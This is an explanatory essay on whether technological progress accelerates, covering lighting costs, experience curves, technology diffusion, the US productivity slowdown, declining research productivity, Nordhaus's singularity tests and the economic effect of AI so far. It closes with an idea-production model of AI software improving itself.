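In the mid-1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kg of firewood in front of a light meter, then lit a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil. The wood lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and gave a brighter light, according to BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Nordhaus wanted to know how long people in different periods had to work for the same amount of light. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb gives off in 54 minutes and a candle in about 77 hours. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists his results:

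| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Palaeolithic (open fire) | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 0.22 hours (13 minutes) |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours (under half a second) |

The price, measured in hours of work, halved about every 22 years in the nineteenth century and about every eight and a half years between 1900 and 1992.

Better lamps explain only part of this, because wages also rose and energy became cheaper. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's separate figures for efficiency, the amount of light from each unit of energy. Efficiency improved by 0.0004% a year between the open fire and the first oil lamps, 0.01% a year from then until the lamps of Babylon, 0.04% from then until the candles of the early nineteenth century, and 3.5% from 1800 to 1992.

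Rates measured over long intervals tend to look slow, as Perreault found with artefacts, but this effect can't easily explain the acceleration, because the total gains also grew. Lighting efficiency increased by a factor of about 40 from the open fire to the candle, and by a factor of about 900 over the next two centuries. A separate series for the United Kingdom, in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, rises from 30 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 to 25,000 in 2000.

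Most of the gain came from new kinds of lamp. The filament bulb of 1883 gave about ten times as much light per watt as an early gas lamp. Filament bulbs then improved by only about 1.6% a year until 1990. The compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68 lumens per watt, almost five times as much as a filament bulb. This fits Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over when an old one levels off, but another method may not always turn up. No lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and if efficiency kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would reach that limit before 2060.

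### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more loosely, to describe any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

Under the older Wright's law, from 1936, cost depends on the total number of units ever made instead of on time. Each time that total doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. Suppose solar panels get 20% cheaper with each doubling, and the total doubles every two years. Costs then fall by about 10.6% a year, as they would under Moore's law. The two laws' predictions differ only if the total starts doubling faster or slower. If it began to double every four years, Moore's law would still predict a fall of 10.6% a year, but Wright's law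 would predict 5.4%.

The difference matters for step 1 of the argument, the claim that gains compound. Wright's law contains a feedback that Moore's law lacks, since cheaper panels sell better and higher sales make them cheaper still. The data barely distinguish the two laws, because the production of most new goods grows at a fairly steady rate. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports a 2013 comparison in which both laws fit past data equally well. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law forecast slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Even if Wright's law forecast clearly better, that wouldn't prove that production drives down costs, because low costs also lead people to buy more.

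### Most technologies improve at a steady rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. Of these, 53 had clearly become cheaper. The rates varied enormously:

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 1.2 years |
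| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Polyester fibre | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | No clear fall | – |

Technologies that do the same job can also improve at very different rates. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

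To see whether such trends last, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and forecast what came next, using only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They treated each year's cost as the previous year's, moved along by a steady trend and then knocked off course by a random shock. Shocks accumulate, and five years of data give only a rough idea of the trend, so in the simplest version of their model the squared error of a forecast *t* years ahead grows in proportion to

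*t* + *t*<sup>2</sup>/5

The formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error (in the logarithm of cost) is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. The actual errors of several thousand forecasts grew roughly as a slightly refined version of the formula predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

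Other studies broadly agree. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, each roughly constant over time. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), short stretches of a technology's improvement record can look like S-curves, but the pattern doesn't last in the long run. The first sign of flattening therefore doesn't prove that a technology has stopped improving.

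On this evidence, the typical technology doesn't accelerate. If so, any overall acceleration must come largely from new technologies that improve faster than the ones they displace, as happened with lamps. But the evidence is limited. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep records of products that are getting better. Many of their series also have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, too few to reveal a slow rise in the rate of improvement.

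### Computers improved faster than exponentially

Longer records do show improvement speeding up. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures of how well machines store, send and process information, three of which were adjusted for cost. Five of the data series go back to the nineteenth century and include punch cards, telegraph cables and mechanical calculators. They kept only the figures that beat all earlier ones, and found that for all six measures the doubling time had shrunk and a constant doubling time fitted the data significantly worse.

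*What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, estimates that computing power per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that.

Nagy and colleagues couldn't determine what kind of acceleration this was. A hyperbolic curve and two exponentials joined at a single break both fitted well, and Kurzweil's preferred curve, on which the growth rate grows exponentially, fitted only slightly worse. Roodman and Hanson have the same dispute about world output, and the much better data here didn't settle it. The hyperbolic fits each imply a finite-time singularity, but the margins of error are too wide for the dates to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to past data may not predict the future. Performance curves also don't show that keeping chips on Moore's schedule has taken far more researchers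 over time.

### Searching for sudden jumps

A technology that usually improves steadily could still leap ahead occasionally, and if AI did, its makers would have little time to understand it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and telecommunications. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by two units a year and reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

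They found ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of a trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. Because they chose trends that looked likely to jump, the share across all technologies should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and rougher count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the ten jumps. One is the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Before 1858, a message between New York and London took more than a week by ship. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, which for a short message was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A message of more than 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. Another is the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives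 by weight had risen from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump of some 7,000 years. It is much less clear that they provided more explosive power per dollar.

Some seemingly sudden jumps came from gradual progress. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of an ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. AI may produce similar surprises if a system becomes useful for some job only after it can do every part of that job.

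The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, was about five times as heavy as any ship before it, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the largest warships of the Royal Navy, which Grace used as a stand-in for large ships generally, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Although ship size had been approaching a finite-time singularity, the *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

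The trends averaged one large, clear jump per thousand years of record, or about a 1% chance per decade. That rate may be too low for a modern technology, since some of the records include centuries in which little happened. Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the modern AI boom in 2012, didn't stand out from the trend in image recognition, although that trend was only two years long.

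### From invention to everyday use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including ones in transport, electricity and steelmaking, in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in a draft of the study (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), and more of the variation came from differences between technologies than between countries.

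Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, even long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy, and reports an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. Part of that drop may be due to missing data. Nobody can yet have observed a 50-year lag for something invented in 2005, so if the recent data leave out the slowest countries, the average will be too short. The older part of the trend doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that diffusion has sped up too.

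A country can adopt a technology and still hardly use it. The share of people or firms that have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve disappears once they also count how much each adopter uses the technology. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich ones do. For older technologies that gap has widened, while the lag before adoption has shrunk.

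### Why factories waited forty years

Rich countries also took decades to get much out of inventions they already had. Steam power did not noticeably raise productivity in Britain until after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine, because the industries that used steam were still a small part of the economy. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts for this finding.

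Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Factory owners first replaced only the engine with an electric power source, and gained little. The benefit came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line, but they also had to change how they trained, hired and managed people.

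New technologies don't always take forty years to raise productivity. Kishtainy notes that computers and communications technology raised it faster than steam had, even though economists complained at the time that they couldn't see the effect. He expects AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies of its kind did, but without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

### Many users, few hours

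Generative AI, which writes text and makes images, spread quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, and found that 40% of adults used it. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, according to a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Spread evenly over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

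How much AI raises output depends more on how many hours people use it than on how many people use it. If 40% of workers each use AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, it assists 1% of all work. If they get 25% more done in those hours, total output rises by 0.25%. If every worker used it for an hour a week, the gain would still be only about 0.6%, but if it assisted half of everyone's hours, the gain would be 12.5%. The survey's own estimate, that AI raises productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, also works out to a 25% gain for each assisted hour.

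The comparison with personal computers also favors AI, because households had to choose and buy an expensive machine, while most people who tried ChatGPT already owned everything they needed. This is a reason to expect AI to spread quickly, but it also makes a first try weaker evidence that someone is committed to using it.

Surveys of particular professions give higher figures. AI Futures Project cites one in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a third in which 62% of programmers used AI to help with code. Such surveys can count someone who asks AI one question a month the same as someone who works with it all day.

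### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution, but argue that it affects the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rebuild themselves around the new way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity, however fast the models improve.

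They argue that safety slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

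AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may deliberate for years before it buys a sepsis detector, but its doctors can open ChatGPT themselves. Because a general-purpose system understands ordinary language, people can give it work much as they would give it to an assistant, without redesigning anything. The group also disputes the lesson from driverless cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group thinks driverless cars took two decades because earlier AI needed so much data, and that future systems may need far less. It also rejects hours of use as a measure, because a single answer can settle an important decision.

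That last reply holds for some decisions but not for the economy as a whole. A good answer about trade policy may matter a great deal, but most work consists of doing things, and in that work the number of hours AI assists limits how much it can add. The point about bold users is stronger. Software for courts and hospitals was always likely to spread slowly, so its history is weak evidence of how fast a tool that anyone can start using in a minute will spread.

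Narayanan presented newer evidence in a July 2026 talk. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether a system gives consistent results, copes with small changes and detects its own failures. Ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time at every task. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it succeeds at, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work.

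Programmers adopted AI agents early, so their work is a useful test. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and then checking, delivering and maintaining it, which he argues AI hasn't reduced. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before, so each programmer could finish at most 50% more projects. That limit disappears if AI also takes over the other two-thirds, as AI Futures Project expects.

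For the economy at large, the evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor. People took up AI very quickly, but at the end of 2025 Kishtainy still described its contribution to productivity as modest. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades has much weaker support. Narayanan says the slowest stage has hardly begun, so nobody has been able to measure how long it takes with AI, and the forecast relies on comparisons with electricity and other older technologies. Adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries, and AI needs less new equipment in an office than motors did in a factory, so fifteen years would fit the record about as well as forty.

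AI Futures Project's main forecast, made in 2025, was that AI would start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. The group expects this to happen inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated, good at using AI and already working with their own latest models, so the forecast doesn't depend on how quickly offices adopt AI. Because the earliest predicted date is 2027, data from 2026 can't refute it. Narayanan accepts part of this argument, defending his own framework only "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. But he doubts that such a system would transform the economy by itself. A new medical treatment, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often last 10 to 15 years.

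Slow diffusion is therefore a good objection to step 4, the claim that change across the world will soon speed up sharply, but a poor one to step 5, the claim that AI may become unrecognisable to its makers. As soon as a new model finishes training, a company can use it in designing the next one, before any hospital or factory has adopted it.

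## Evidence that progress has slowed since about 1970

American workers' output per hour is growing no faster now than it did in their grandparents' time. If technology had kept accelerating, it should be growing faster. The United States is the most useful country to check because it has led in most technologies for over a century, so copying from abroad explains little of its growth.

### Output per hour, and the part nobody can account for

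The whole-economy figures below come from two papers by the economist Robert Gordon, *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) and *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018). The business figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Coverage | Yearly growth in output per hour | Yearly growth in total factor productivity |
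|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | Whole economy | 1.50% | – |
| 1920–1970 | Whole economy | 2.82% | – |
| 1970–2006 | Whole economy | 1.75% | – |
| 2006–2016 | Whole economy | 0.97% | – |
| 1990–2000 | Private business, except farms | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | Private business, except farms | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | Private business, except farms | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | Private business, except farms | 2.2% | 1.0% |

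The business figures leave out government and non-profit organisations and tend to be higher, so they aren't directly comparable with Gordon's. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in 72 years at the 2006–2016 rate. Growth has since risen. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it averaged 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, the same as the average since 1947.

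An hour of work can produce more because the worker has better training or more equipment, or because people have found better ways of doing things. Total factor productivity is an attempt to isolate the last of these. In 2025, output per hour in private business rose by 2.2%. Extra capital per hour accounted for 0.9 percentage points and a more skilled workforce for 0.4. The remaining 0.8 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding) was growth in total factor productivity, which includes the effects of new technology, but also of economies of scale and of workers moving to more productive firms.

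Gordon found that education and capital added about the same amount to growth in 1890–1920, 1920–1970 and 1970–2014. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two, so it explains the whole mid-century boom. American productivity growth rose and then fell, which is inconsistent with a single accelerating curve. The fall also fits Roodman's finding that world output since 1990 has been lower than his model predicted.

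### Great inventions and low-hanging fruit

Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that some inventions matter much more than others, and that an unusual number of important ones arrived together in the late nineteenth century. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed almost everything people did at work and at home, and some improvements, such as bringing running water into houses, could be made only once. Since 1970, he argues, progress has been rapid in entertainment, communication and computing but slow in food, clothing, housing and transport.

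Industry figures support the view that progress has become narrow. The Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown* reports that industries producing information technology made up about 2.5% of output but accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. In a comment that Gordon summarises, the economic historian Gregory Clark calculated that over 80% of company research spending takes place in industries that produce less than 5% of the economy's value. Clark also imagined that cooks and cleaners brought from the fourteenth century to the present could do many of today's service jobs with little training.

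Tyler Cowen, another economist, gave a similar explanation in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). The United States had grown quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit": free land, powerful technologies to exploit, and bright children with little schooling. About 6% of young Americans finished high school in 1900 and about 60% in 1960, an increase that no country can repeat. Cowen thought the stagnation would eventually end, while Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow only 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. Gordon started with the average growth rate for 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, which was 1.38%, and subtracted 0.18 percentage points because education was improving more slowly. He left out the computer boom of 1994–2004 because he thought it was unlikely to recur.

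Growth since 2019 has probably exceeded that forecast, even allowing for the difference in coverage, though 14 years of the forecast period remain. Both explanations are also easier to apply to the past than to the future. Nobody in 1860 could have known that a cluster of great inventions was coming, and even if growth depends on rare inventions, AI could be one of them.

Gordon was also puzzled that Americans were receiving more patents than ever while productivity grew more slowly than in any earlier decade on record. Kelly and colleagues also found a wave of breakthrough patents after 1980. Gordon's explanation is that the digital revolution has matured, so each new invention now raises productivity less.

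### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If 2% annual growth once took 100 researchers and now takes 400, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

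The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Crops and medicine mostly followed the same pattern. American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on improving them grew between 3-fold and 25-fold, depending on the crop and which research is counted. The number of new drugs approved per researcher fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one year. That figure had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research doesn't get harder every year in every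 field.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that, for the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth in total factor productivity had fallen by almost half. Research productivity, the ratio of growth to research effort, was therefore 41 times lower.

Critics have objected to both halves of the calculation. The writer Alexey Guzey argues that total factor productivity is a bad measure of innovation because it falls in recessions, even though people don't lose technical knowledge then. This objection is fair for single years but less so for averages over decades, and the results for chips, crops and drugs don't use total factor productivity.

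A deeper problem is that Bloom and colleagues count equal percentage gains as equal progress. By their measure, going from one million transistors to two million counts as much as going from one billion to two billion. Someone who counted the transistors added would conclude that chip researchers had become far more productive. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity normally rises by a constant amount each year, which would make its percentage growth rate fall over time. But even if research had added the same absolute amount every year since the 1930s, adding that amount would have come to require 23 times as much effort.

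The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Ideas may be getting harder to find, or more teams may be pursuing the same ones, in which case each extra researcher adds less even though the problems are no harder. Either way, the finding counts against the simple version of step 1, the claim that gains compound, because even with better tools, sustaining the same percentage rate of progress took a growing number of researchers.

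### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in the content of research by scoring 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on how later work cited them. If later researchers cite a paper but not the work it built on, the paper has probably replaced that work, whereas if they cite both, it has probably just added to it.

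Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

Average scores fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010.

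Part of this decline came from faulty data. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues showed that many older works appeared in the databases with no references, often because the database had failed to record them. Any such work scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because later works can lower its score only by citing its references. These records become rarer over time, which lowers the average. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to them, but Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains after these records are removed, so the dispute is now about its size. Longer reference lists may also distort the scores, because they give later authors more chances to cite something old.

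Even the original study found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total number of works grew enormously. For the pace of technology, the number of disruptive works matters more than their share, just as total innovations matter more than Huebner's innovations per head. A constant number from a much larger research system would be consistent with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, and would show neither acceleration nor collapse.

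### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus asked how anyone would know if computers were about to cause explosive economic growth. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, so growth doesn't have to become infinite. The cost of computing had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, but this alone is weak evidence of a coming singularity, because people need other goods, such as food, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials.

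The effect on growth depends on how easily computing can replace those other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25 and the price of computing halves relative to wages, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so they spend 19% more on it relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. An elasticity above 1 means the fast-improving input takes a growing share of the economy and raises total growth, while below 1 its share shrinks and the slow-improving inputs hold growth back. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce, and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

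He first checked consumer spending. Growth would rise if consumers spent a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest. In 89 categories of American spending since 1929, that share shrank slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He then applied six tests to production and concluded that the singularity is not near, a conclusion he kept in the version published in 2021. The right-hand column shows newer evidence for the same tests.

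| Test | Why it matters | Result in 2017 | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Explosive growth requires it | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Leans negative |
| 2. Is productivity growth rising? | It is the main prediction | Negative | Negative: better than in 2007–2019, but only average since 1947 |
| 3. Is capital's share of income rising? | Machines should earn more of the total | Positive | Positive: labour's share is at a record low of 53.0% |
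| 4. Is capital growing ever faster than output? | Improving machines should pile up | Negative | Negative: output per unit of capital rose 0.1% a year in 2019–2025 |
| 5. Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | It should eventually dominate | Positive | Positive: intellectual property provided 1.6 of 2.7 points of capital growth in 2024, up from 1.4 of 3.0 in 2019 |
| 6. Is productivity surging in industries that use computers? | Gains missed in the computer industry should appear there | Negative | Unclear without figures for each industry |

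The first reading relies on *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), in which Sebastian Gechert and colleagues pooled 3,186 estimates of the elasticity. The average was 0.9, but it fell to about 0.3 after they corrected for selective publication and weak methods. The fourth reading uses the official measure of capital services, which differs somewhat from the one Nordhaus used.

Nordhaus expected growth to pass 20% a year once capital's share of income reached about 80%. That share had been rising by 0.47 points a year since 2000, which put the date around 2100. The share of income that doesn't go to labour is now 47%, and at the same pace it would reach 80% in about 2096, so nine more years of data have barely changed the estimate.

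These tests are better at showing that an explosion hasn't begun than at predicting when one will. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, but in his simulation the changes speed up. The elasticity could also jump. Past estimates come from technologies that needed workers to run them, such as tractors and spreadsheets, so they would be a poor guide to AI systems that can replace workers entirely. Nordhaus points out that removing one of an aeroplane's two pilots doubles output per pilot, while removing the last one ends the need for pilots.

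### Missing goods and delayed gains

Some argue that the statistics leave out much of the progress. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official figures did not capture an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Free maps and video calls add little to measured output, however useful they are.

Gains missing from the statistics can explain the slowdown only if they have grown since 1970, and the statistics missed large gains before then too. American infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950, a gain that output figures don't include. The consumer price index left out cars until 1936, by which time they had already improved greatly. If statisticians had missed one percentage point of growth a year both before and after 1970, the true slowdown would be as large as the measured one. Gordon thinks they missed more before 1970, which would make the true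 slowdown larger.

In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian Ian Morris accepted that growth in industrial economies looks slow but denied that innovation has slowed. He said people are creating "wildly new technologies" whose effects have "not yet spilled over" into growth but soon will on a large scale.

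Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity, so a long delay is plausible. Productivity can even appear to fall at first, because statisticians count the hours that staff spend redesigning their work around a new tool but not the improved organisation they are building. The benefit appears later, as extra output that the measured inputs don't explain. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

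The argument that productivity gains arrive late is weaker for older digital technology. The boom from computers came in 1994–2004, when output per hour grew by 2.26% a year, and then growth fell again. Morris's reply therefore depends mostly on the newest inventions, especially AI, and he gave no date by which the lack of a surge would prove him wrong.

### What AI has added so far

Building AI affects output differently from using it, and the building comes first. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year). By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra spending and found that it had raised GDP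 by only about 0.3%. Share prices also rose during the boom, which encourages people to spend more, and including this effect brings the total to about 0.6%.

The effect is small because Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports. If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP doesn't change because statisticians subtract imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates that AI investment produced 92% of American growth in 2025, 39% or "basically zero", depending largely on how economists treated imported parts. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) also finds that imports offset much of the investment.

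None of this measures whether AI makes people more productive. Furman thinks it has begun to, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), finding that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. But they say AI is speeding up research, and cite the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

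Others are more optimistic. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend in output per hour at 2.5% a year, close to the boom that began in the 1990s. Official figures show that growth in output per hour rose from 2.0% in 2023 to 3.2% in 2024, then slowed to 2.3% in 2025. This gives little support to the view, reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies started to benefit from AI.

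With swings of that size, an AI contribution of two or three tenths of a point a year would be almost impossible to detect. The sharp acceleration in step 4 would add several points a year, which would be hard to miss.

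## Why growth might speed up again if machines do the research

Kremer's loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra inventors. AI could restore the loop, since a company can run more AI researchers by buying more chips or by improving the software so that the same chips can run more of them. In Roodman's rough calculations, growth exploded only if labour, with its share of 0.3, grew along with output. Machines that can do any worker's job would let labour grow that way again.

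Economists have modeled Good's idea of an intelligence explosion mathematically. In their models, whether an explosion happens depends on a few numbers that people can try to measure.

### The equation for producing ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 74%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once *A* has doubled. Bloom and colleagues found this kind of decline in research productivity for chips, crops and drugs.

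The returns ratio, *r*, is λ divided by β. For technology to grow at a steady rate, *R*<sup>λ</sup> has to grow as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>, so technology grows *r* times as fast as the number of researchers. If *r* is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, progress gradually slows, however high *r* is.

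### When the researchers are software

Now suppose that AI can do every part of AI research as well as a person can, and let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of each chip. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Since *R* is now proportional to *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup> = constant × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

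This is the same growth equation that von Foerster and Roodman fitted to history, with *B* equal to λ − β. If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement adds more than enough researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, so progress accelerates even without new chips or people. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows down. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

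| Doubling | Time it takes if *r* = 0.8 | Time it takes if *r* = 1 | Time it takes if *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10th | 57 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| 20th | 27 years | 12 months | 26 days |

The doubling times in the right-hand column add up to 7.7 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity.

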